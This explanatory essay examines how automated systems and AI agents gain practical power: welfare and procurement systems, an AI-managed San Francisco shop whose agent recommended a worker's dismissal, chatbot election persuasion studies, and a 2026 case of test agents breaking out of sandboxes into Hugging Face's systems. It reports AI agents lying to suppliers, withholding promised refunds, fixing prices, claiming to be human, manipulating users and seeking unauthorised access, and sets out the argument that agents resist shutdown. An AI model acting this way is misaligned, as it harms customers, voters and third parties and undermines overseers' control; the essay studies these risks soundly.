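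Robodebt had the first two of these virtues, because it was fast and applied the same rule to everyone. Consistency is valuable when the rule is right, but applying a wrong rule consistently repeats the mistake in every case. A hundred officials using their own judgement would probably have made different mistakes and got some cases right.

The third virtue, resistance to bribery, depends on whom bribers can still influence. A briber who can no longer influence the official judging a tender may turn to the people who write the specifications, maintain the registers or adjust the system. There are fewer of them, which makes them easier to watch, but each can affect many more contracts. The AKSHI case also suggests that bidders could still be intimidated even if an AI evaluator could not. A technology businessman said that men put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew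 complaints about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders arranged the kidnapping.

### Do officials correct the machine?

Both governments had people with the power to correct a wrong result. This protection is weaker the more often reviewers accept the system's recommendation without checking it.

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. This figure alone does not prove that staff were careless. If a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who changes ten recommendations, or 1%, may have corrected ten of the 50 errors, or may have corrected none and changed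 ten correct recommendations.

An experiment can separate these possibilities because the researchers know which advice is faulty. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some participants used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the AI. The participants were not government officials, and an experiment has lower stakes than a real job.

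Some evidence on officials complicates the usual explanation that people trust computers too much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than an equivalent one from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, which may have made them warier than usual. Still, the result suggests that replacing a computer's advice with a colleague's would not solve the problem. People often go along with advice from either, and how an office organises the review probably matters more than where the advice comes from.

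| | Reviewer is a real check | Reviewer is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Sees the payslips or the bids | Sees only the system's result |
| Time | Has enough to examine the case | Has a daily quota that allows a minute or two |
| Authority | Can reject the result alone | Must justify every rejection to a supervisor |
| If the reviewer does nothing | The decision waits | The recommendation takes effect |

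An agency can test its reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their work and counting how many they catch. It would learn far more from this than from the override rate, but the test would use some of the time that automation was meant to save.

A reviewer may also see the case too late. Suppose 12 companies bid to build a road, and the AI system excludes nine because of their paperwork. The commission can study the other three for a week and choose freely among them, but if the system wrongly excluded the best bid, the commission will never consider it. Power over which options reach the people who make the final choice is called agenda control. A system that drafts the specifications has even more of it, because it can discourage companies from bidding at all. Reviewing each stage, as Albania plans, is better than reviewing only the final ranking, provided that the reviewers also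 look at rejected bids.

### Authority on paper and decisions in practice

Under Robodebt, Australian law gave senior officials and their delegates the authority to decide debts. In practice, the program set many people's debts by income averaging, a method that officials and ministers had adopted. The software had no purpose of its own and made no unexpected choices, but it could still determine what a person owed because the people with the authority to check its figures did not check them.

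The agency could have stopped sending Robodebt letters on any day. In Wiener's terms, noticing and understanding the mistake took much less time than acting on it, the reverse of what happened at Knight Capital. Recipients, lawyers and tribunal members understood the mistake but could not stop the system, and the people who could stop it had reasons not to. The courts eventually forced a decision, and the government regained full control because it could go back to investigating cases by hand. It refunded money but could not undo the deaths or the years people had lived with false debts.

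Rama has formal authority over Diella, and the commissions over individual tenders. In practice, people also still appear to make the decisions. This could change without a new decree if commissions became used to approving what the system recommends. Whoever administers the system would also gain some influence, and the decrees already place it under the prime minister. Moving procurement work to AI could therefore concentrate power in a few people even if the AI never pursued goals of its own.

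Stopping Diella today would mainly inconvenience users of e-Albania. Once tenders depend on it, someone would have to catch a mistake before the state signs the contract and the builder starts work. Rama promises that anyone will be able to check the process by hand. This would help a losing bidder if the check happens before the state signs and the bidder is not afraid to ask for it.

Albania could remove Diella's title with another decree, but taking back the work would be harder. The government has already moved procurement out of its ministries and main agencies and into a central purchasing body, which it wants to turn into a specialised institution. The state will be able to do without the AI system as long as that body keeps people who can write a specification and judge a bid without its help. If the body lets them go because the system does the work well, the ministries will no longer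 have anyone to replace them.

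## A San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent

Luna, an AI agent that manages a gift shop in San Francisco, makes many more decisions than Diella, which has a minister's title but seems to decide very little. Luna's decisions affect only a few people, though. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, opened the shop in April 2026, and Luna named it Andon Market. In August the company announced that Luna had fired an employee.

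### What Luna decides

Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna had to stay within the budget and turn a profit, though SFist (2026) reports that the founders didn't expect a profit. It advertised jobs on Indeed and LinkedIn, interviewed applicants by phone and found painters on Yelp, according to the blog Banapana (2026). It failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

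| | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Designs the brand, sets the opening hours | Sign the lease, obtain the permits |
| Trade | Chooses the stock, sets prices, places orders | Set the budget and the goal |
| Staff | Chooses whom to hire, plans the shifts | Employ the workers, guarantee their pay, correct breaches of labour law |
| Daily work | Writes to suppliers, keeps the accounts, takes payments | Unpack deliveries, look after the shop floor |
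| Problems | Reports them to "the Board" | Answer as the Board, and step in when they want to |

Luna published Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* on its thirteenth day in charge. The post describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human approval. That week, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and made deals to sell local artists' work on commission. When a checkout tool broke, Luna referred the problem to the Board.

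Luna is a role that different AI models have filled. It started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was running on Claude Opus 4.8 by the time of the dismissal. Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would keep switching to the best model available. The records and tools carry over, so a new model's information about the staff is limited to what it can find in those records.

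The workers have more say than the table suggests. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Felix Carson, one of the clerks, said it is almost as if he runs the store and an AI keeps a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson still calls Luna a decent manager, mainly because it is flexible about time off. An employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity".

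### How the dismissal happened

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* prints several of Luna's messages. Together with the shop's logs, which Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported on for TIME, they give a fairly clear sequence:

1. Andon Labs asked Luna whether the shop had basic rules for its workers. It had none, so Luna wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could cost a worker hours or the job.
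2. The handbook dropped out of Luna's working memory. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.
3. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It advised against dismissal because there was no earlier formal step on file, but offered to go further if the staff saw a reason to.
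4. A staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline, and asked Luna to think about whether this was "really the right fit".
5. Luna recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

According to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), Petersson admitted to TIME that the message in step 4 was "a leading question" that signalled the answer he wanted. He also said that a human manager would have acted sooner.

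Some details of the dismissal are unclear. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, writes that Luna had given progressive warnings for months, but Luna's own message about the empty file counts against this. Stan also writes that people carried out the dismissal, while Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes Luna going through the process and informing the employee and the other staff. Both may be right, since Luna could have sent the messages while Andon Labs, the legal employer, ended the contract. When the employee later left the shop empty during a shift, Luna noted that this supported a "separation already greenlit", so somebody had evidently approved the dismissal by then.

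The claim that "an AI fired a worker" is about half right. Luna reviewed the record and recommended dismissal, which is a large part of what a manager does in such a case. But it did not raise the matter, it first recommended a warning, and it had no legal power to end anyone's employment. The staff member's message contained both a new fact (the earlier conversations) and a hint, and we can't tell from one case which of them changed the recommendation. Andon Labs could find out by giving the same model the same facts, first in neutral words and then with a hint that the employee deserved another chance.

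Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the most advanced models made the same decision, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays kept the leading question, they mostly measured how models respond to a boss who wants someone fired.

In the welfare and procurement cases, the worry was that officials would approve whatever the machine recommended. But at Andon Market, one of the people had prompted the AI to make the recommendation they then reviewed. This may be the more common danger in ordinary firms. A manager who wants to dismiss someone can keep asking an agreeable AI system until it recommends dismissal, then tell the worker that the system decided.

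Andon Labs says this is the first such dismissal that it knows of, but much simpler software had come close years earlier. Documents that became public in 2019 described an Amazon warehouse system that tracked each worker's output and automatically generated warnings and terminations, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. That system applied a productivity rule to a very large workforce, so it affected people's jobs far more than Luna has.

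### Five months of accounts

The shop loses money. According to etailment (2026), just over $60,000 of the $100,000 remained after about five months. Revenue was around $20,000, and the AI cost about the same. However, an SFGate reporter who visited in September, quoted by Slashdot, found revenue "lagging far behind" the cost of the AI, so the two may not have been quite equal. The September figures appear to be the latest in the press.

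In the early weeks, Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. The shop's revenue of $20,000 over five months averages about $130 a day, which is less than the rent of $250 a day.

The remaining balance also makes the shop look healthier than it is. If all the revenue went back into the budget, then

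spending from the budget = fall in balance + revenue = $40,000 + $20,000 = $60,000

But five months' rent comes to $37,500, the AI cost about $20,000, and Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock within the first weeks, according to Good Morning America. That adds up to about $72,500 before wages. Andon Labs must be paying some of the costs separately, unless the landlord waived part of the rent.

Some of the losses come from Luna's bad decisions. It charges $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. It also makes buying things awkward. Carson was not allowed to sell the SFGate reporter an Olipop soda, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. But plenty of new gift shops with human managers also lose money, and nobody has tested how a person would do with the same site and budget.

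Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May 2026 the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Mona secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. The company says this happened because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so Mona forgets old orders once they fall outside that limit. Luna lost its handbook in a similar way, and forgetting is probably the main practical obstacle to letting either agent run unsupervised for months.

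### Vending machines, real and simulated

Andon Labs had already spent a year on a smaller version of this problem. In Project Vend, the company and Anthropic let a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with real customers and real money.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius was good at finding suppliers. Anthropic reports that the agent quickly found two sources of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone wanted. But it passed up easy profits, let employees talk it into steep discounts, and lost money. It also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

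For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, better tools and revised instructions, and added other AI agents as colleagues. Claudius then sourced goods reliably and priced them at a profit. Anthropic found that it was still too eager to please and therefore easy to exploit. It also made legal mistakes. It offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and was ready to agree on a price for a future delivery of onions until somebody pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. When the Wall Street Journal put a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock.

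The simulated results look much better. Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' standard test, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Software plays the suppliers and customers, and the score is the agent's final bank balance. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model. Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance. It lied to suppliers about their rivals' prices, and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay.

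In a version with several competing machines, the same model wrote to its three rivals and proposed common prices. They agreed, and it wrote approvingly that the coordination had worked. If they had been real companies, this would plainly have been price-fixing. The agents left a written agreement of the kind that cartel investigators look for, unlike the simulated trading programs, which learned to hold back from competing without exchanging any messages.

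There are good reasons not to apply these results to a real shop. Simulated customers buy according to a formula and don't try to get free goods, such as a PlayStation. The simulated machine needs no clerks and has almost no rent. Andon Labs also saw signs that Opus 4.6 had identified its setting as a simulation, which may have made it more likely to cheat. Still, the profits show that a model can follow a consistent business strategy over a long series of decisions. Such a strategy can include cheating when the instructions mention only money, which is at least a reason to look for the same behaviour in real businesses.

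### Can an AI own a shop?

Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique, and Luna's name appears there with the title "Owner". This is just advertising, because Luna cannot legally own the shop. Only a legal person can own property or be a party to a contract, which means a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises. Luna is software that belongs to Andon Labs.

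Luna can nevertheless make contracts on behalf of Andon Labs, so the company owes the money when Luna orders candles. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions.

The company is also responsible for Luna's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words. Employment cases are moving toward holding companies responsible too. *From Hire to Fire* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over 40 sued a company whose software had screened more than 100 of his job applications, all unsuccessful. A court let the claim proceed for similar applicants across the country. The article predicts that AI-based firing will lead to wrongful termination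 claims. An employer would struggle to defend against such a claim if it could not explain why its agent chose to fire a particular worker.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing company law already offers a way round the need for a legal person. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members:

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
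2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person leaves, under a clause that says the company will continue without members.

The LLC can now own a shop, hold money and sue people, and the software directs it. The software has no legal status of its own, and Bayern argues that it doesn't need any.

The last step is the weak one because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace, and suggests that if it can't, two LLCs could own each other. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept either arrangement. American banks must also identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. The method remains mostly theoretical, and a company that tried it openly would probably prompt legislators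 to change the law to prevent it.

Idaho ruled out AI personhood by law in 2022, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it. These laws do not clearly stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the method more directly, since it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's directors or managers.

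Even a law like Ohio's would be hard to apply to a business like Andon Market, because the owners are human, the company is ordinary, and a person could hold the title of manager while Luna keeps choosing the stock and planning the shifts. Albania's Constitutional Court faced the same problem with Diella.

### Who controls the shop

Luna decides what the shop sells, sets the prices and schedules the staff. People chose the shop's goal, and they effectively made the only decision so far that could lead to someone losing their job. Carson and his colleagues also decide many things on the shop floor by ignoring instructions that make no sense.

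Andon Labs can usually stop Luna in time. The budget caps what Luna can lose, as a pre-trade limit does for a broker, and ordering too many candles does little harm before someone can arrange a return. Mistakes about employment are more urgent because they affect a worker immediately. According to etailment, Andon Labs has had to step in several times when Luna overlooked labour law and the employees had not noticed. The founders say they monitor every interaction. An ordinary shop owner would buy the agent to avoid that work, and might learn of an unlawful shift pattern only when a worker complained.

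Andon Labs could easily take the power back by canceling the card and giving the passwords to Carson, who knows the shop. It would still owe the rent, $270,000 over the three years, but that obligation comes from a lease that people signed.

The experiment shows that an agent can open a shop and recruit people to work in it, using ordinary websites, a phone and a credit card, without any change in the law. It is much weaker evidence about how soon such businesses will spread, because there is only one shop and press attention brings in some visitors who want to see the AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs guarantees the workers' pay, which may be why they tolerate an erratic manager. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. Its main customers are AI laboratories, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, and in September it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform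 meant to let anyone hand a business over to agents. It has been frank about Luna's failures, which is some reassurance.

The subsidy matters most, because an unsubsidised shop with these accounts would be heading for closure. For now, competition therefore discourages owners from giving an agent this job. That could change quickly as models improve and their running costs fall, and the agents that succeed may not resemble Luna. Petersson welcomes its kindness to the staff, but points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. Andon Labs can afford a manager that answers a late employee with "no problem at all", but an owner who had to pay the rent out of sales would have a reason to pick a more ruthless one.

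## Chatbots that advise and persuade voters

Any power a chatbot that discusses politics has over an election comes from what people believe and do after talking to it. It can't vote, pass a law or spend public money. It also has no budget, so its power can't be limited the way Andon Labs can limit Luna's, by limiting what it can spend.

One evening in September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) prints part of the conversation. When Johnson brought up immigration, the chatbot split the subject into border enforcement, illegal immigration, asylum, legal immigration and refugee resettlement. It listed measures the sitting senator had supported and said it had found less detailed material on her opponent.

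A calculator has one correct answer to give, but ChatGPT could have answered Johnson correctly in many ways, depending on how it divided the subject, which measures it mentioned and how it treated a candidate who had published little. These choices can favour one side even if every sentence is true. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter found that Claude had plenty of useful information about a California campaign finance measure but summed the measure up as giving candidates more funding choices, when the reporter thought it was really about the influence of big money.

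### Election information before the 2026 midterms

Most Americans did not use chatbots for election information or advice before the November 2026 elections. A September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre, found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives lower figures of 12% for finding out how to vote and 10% for deciding whom to vote for. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found in October that only 8% were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, or about 3% of adults. The polls probably differ partly because AP-NORC's wording also counted people who only planned to use AI.

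Voters who asked chatbots could get wrong answers to simple questions. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers given in October about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or inaccurate one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

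Microsoft replied that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections and was still testing them. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used the connection meant for programmers, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared this connection with the ordinary website and got similar results. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a test that year in which election officials and AI researchers rated more than half of the answers inaccurate. Chatbots have probably improved since, but the two tests used different questions and methods, so comparing them doesn't show by how much.

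NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative in New York. All five declined at first. When the voter claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Google's Gemini provided one. Giving a list of left-leaning candidates to someone who asked for exactly that is hardly manipulation, but the test shows that a chatbot's first refusal does not reliably predict what it will do later in the conversation.

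### Better than debate champions

A chatbot can also argue for a position and answer each objection as the listener raises it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI and skilled people do this.

Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether the persuader was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

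| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers coached debaters by letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

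When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, it lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

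Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain. Adding more facts made arguments more persuasive, but tailoring them to people's attitudes and demographics did little, though people often worry that chatbots will exploit personal information about each voter. Conversations were still 41% to 52% more effective than fixed messages, so the useful kind of adaptation may be just answering what the person has said.

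In a final experiment, Hackenburg's team gave participants £1 each and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing a vote.

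### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and were getting paid for it. A more realistic test is to add persuasion to a chatbot that people already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
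- Another used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its user raised a relevant topic, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. An open conversation stays on the subject throughout. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation, Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

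### From an experiment to an election

A rough estimate of what persuasive chatbots could do to an election needs three numbers:

share of voters who switch ≈ share who have the conversation × share of those it switches × share of the effect left on election day

The second number can be fairly large. In election experiments described in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed their stated vote after talking to a partisan chatbot, and one in 25 did so in the United States. Suppose that a campaign gets 5% of voters to have such a conversation, that one in ten of them switch, and that a third of the effect survives. Then

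0.05 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0017

or about one voter in 600. This could decide a very close election but not most elections.

The first number is probably the hardest to increase. Simon argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. The cost of reaching voters also uses up much of the saving from replacing human campaigners with software. Chen and colleagues estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures predate the newest models.

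People who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot may also differ from those who don't. The campaign's supporters may be happy to chat, but persuading them gains it few votes. Disclosing the bot's purpose can also make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that participants who knew the purpose of a campaign's chatbot argued back more and were less persuaded. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a similar warning did not detectably weaken an AI's arguments against conspiracy theories. Such warnings may do less to weaken evidence against a false belief than arguments for one side of a policy dispute.

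The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but voters would also hear from the other side. If both parties use equally good chatbots, much of the effect should cancel out.

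Changing a person's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that despite these experiments, there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are already deciding elections, but it is weaker evidence against small effects, because a shift of one voter in 600 would be very hard to separate from the effects of everything else in a campaign.

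### People who ask to be told

Some users give a chatbot authority without being persuaded to. For *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead this person about what lives in the forest, pressure them into a judgement that doesn't reflect their values, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their position.

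Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, which could still mean nearly 1,500 cases. Some users called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

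Problems like these were concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, so the study is only indirect evidence about voting. It mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Deferring also isn't always a mistake, since people sensibly defer to doctors. But two findings are still worrying. Moderate or severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave feedback might explain that. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. If a company trains its models on such ratings, it may reward the models for encouraging users to rely on AI.

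### Whose aims the persuasion serves

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which position to argue for. The results are therefore mainly evidence of what a campaign, a lobbying firm or a government could do with a persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

The company that makes a chatbot can influence voters without running a campaign. It could favour one party even if every party had the same chatbot, because it decides which positions the model will argue for, which sources the model searches and how the model responds when voters ask for a recommendation. OpenAI says it monitors ChatGPT to keep its answers politically neutral, but NPR notes that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources.

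These settings can also protect voters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss conspiracy theories with AI models. The models could raise belief in a theory as well as lower it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

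The eight-week experiment is the closest thing to a test of a company that secretly slants its chatbot, and the result of about one point is fairly reassuring. But a real company could slant its chatbot for years, on many subjects, and reach a far larger share of voters than any campaign could persuade to have a conversation.

None of this evidence concerns an AI pursuing a political aim of its own. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes the closest result, from a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. It still used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8% of its responses, compared with 30.3% when they told it to manipulate. So a model may use methods that nobody asked for, although in this study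 people supplied the goal. A misaligned model would have the same persuasive abilities, and could use them on its supervisors as well as on voters.

### Influence is hard to notice and revoke

Voters still decide how to vote, and most do so without a chatbot. Those who use one share some of the decision with the company that configured it and with whoever wrote the pages it draws on. They may not realise that the chatbot's selection of facts amounts to a recommendation, whereas officials who approve a program's recommendations know they are receiving them.

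A voter can end a conversation with a chatbot at any moment, but this helps only if they notice something wrong. In one answer that NPR saw, Claude gave voters in a Michigan district deadlines for registering online and by post that were later than the real ones. Voters could easily correct the mistake before the real deadlines, but afterwards they could no longer register by either method. Voters may never notice covert persuasion, and nobody reruns an election because some voters were misinformed.

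This power is even harder to take back, because nobody formally granted it. A company can cancel an agent's credit card, and Albania could repeal the decree on Diella, but a person who deletes a chatbot keeps any opinion it gave them, and may remember it as their own conclusion. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) adds that watchdogs cannot track messages that only one person sees, whereas rivals and journalists can answer a misleading billboard. Checking a few sample conversations is not enough either, since different users can get different answers, according to the headline of Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

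Voters' main protection is that they have other sources. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the AI's false arguments. David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on that study, told Marketplace that people should put the same question to several models and ask about any differences. Chatbots can also correct other sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time, which one expert thought would be an excellent result for students using a search engine.

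Comparing chatbots' answers is less useful if they all rely on the same web pages. Campaigns now write material for chatbots to find and repeat, so three chatbots that give the same answer may all be drawing on one campaign's website. A voter can check a registration deadline with the election office, but no office can settle what a campaign finance measure is really about, so a voter needs to hear from people who disagree about it.

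## AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems that nobody had given them access to. In the largest case, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These break-ins are the best evidence so far on the old argument that a capable agent will tend to seek power even if nobody tells it to.

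### Why an agent might seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument well known. It doesn't assume that a machine enjoys power. In outline:

1. An agent has a goal, and chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with access to more systems, more resources (such as money and computing power) and freedom from interruption.
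3. A capable enough agent will notice this and find ways to get these things.
4. It will therefore try to get them, unless its training makes it unwilling or its surroundings prevent it.
5. An agent that gets enough of them could end up with lasting control over things that people care about.

A small calculation shows why freedom from interruption is on the list. Suppose an agent could bring about any of n final outcomes. Switching it off leads to one of them, and letting it run keeps the other n − 1 within reach. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent is aiming for, then

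chance that staying on serves its goal better = (n − 1)/n

This is 90% for ten outcomes and 99.9% for a thousand.

The weak point is the assumption that every goal is equally likely. Developers don't pick a model's goals at random, and they can reward it for finishing a job and stopping. Getting more access also takes effort. An agent that has to add up a column of figures gains nothing by breaking into a second computer. An agent has most to gain from a break-in when it can't do its task with the means it already has, and OpenAI's test included many tasks like that.

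### A hacking test with impossible tasks

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can hack. Each task names a program with a known flaw. The agent must break in through that flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It also switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do.

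Most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

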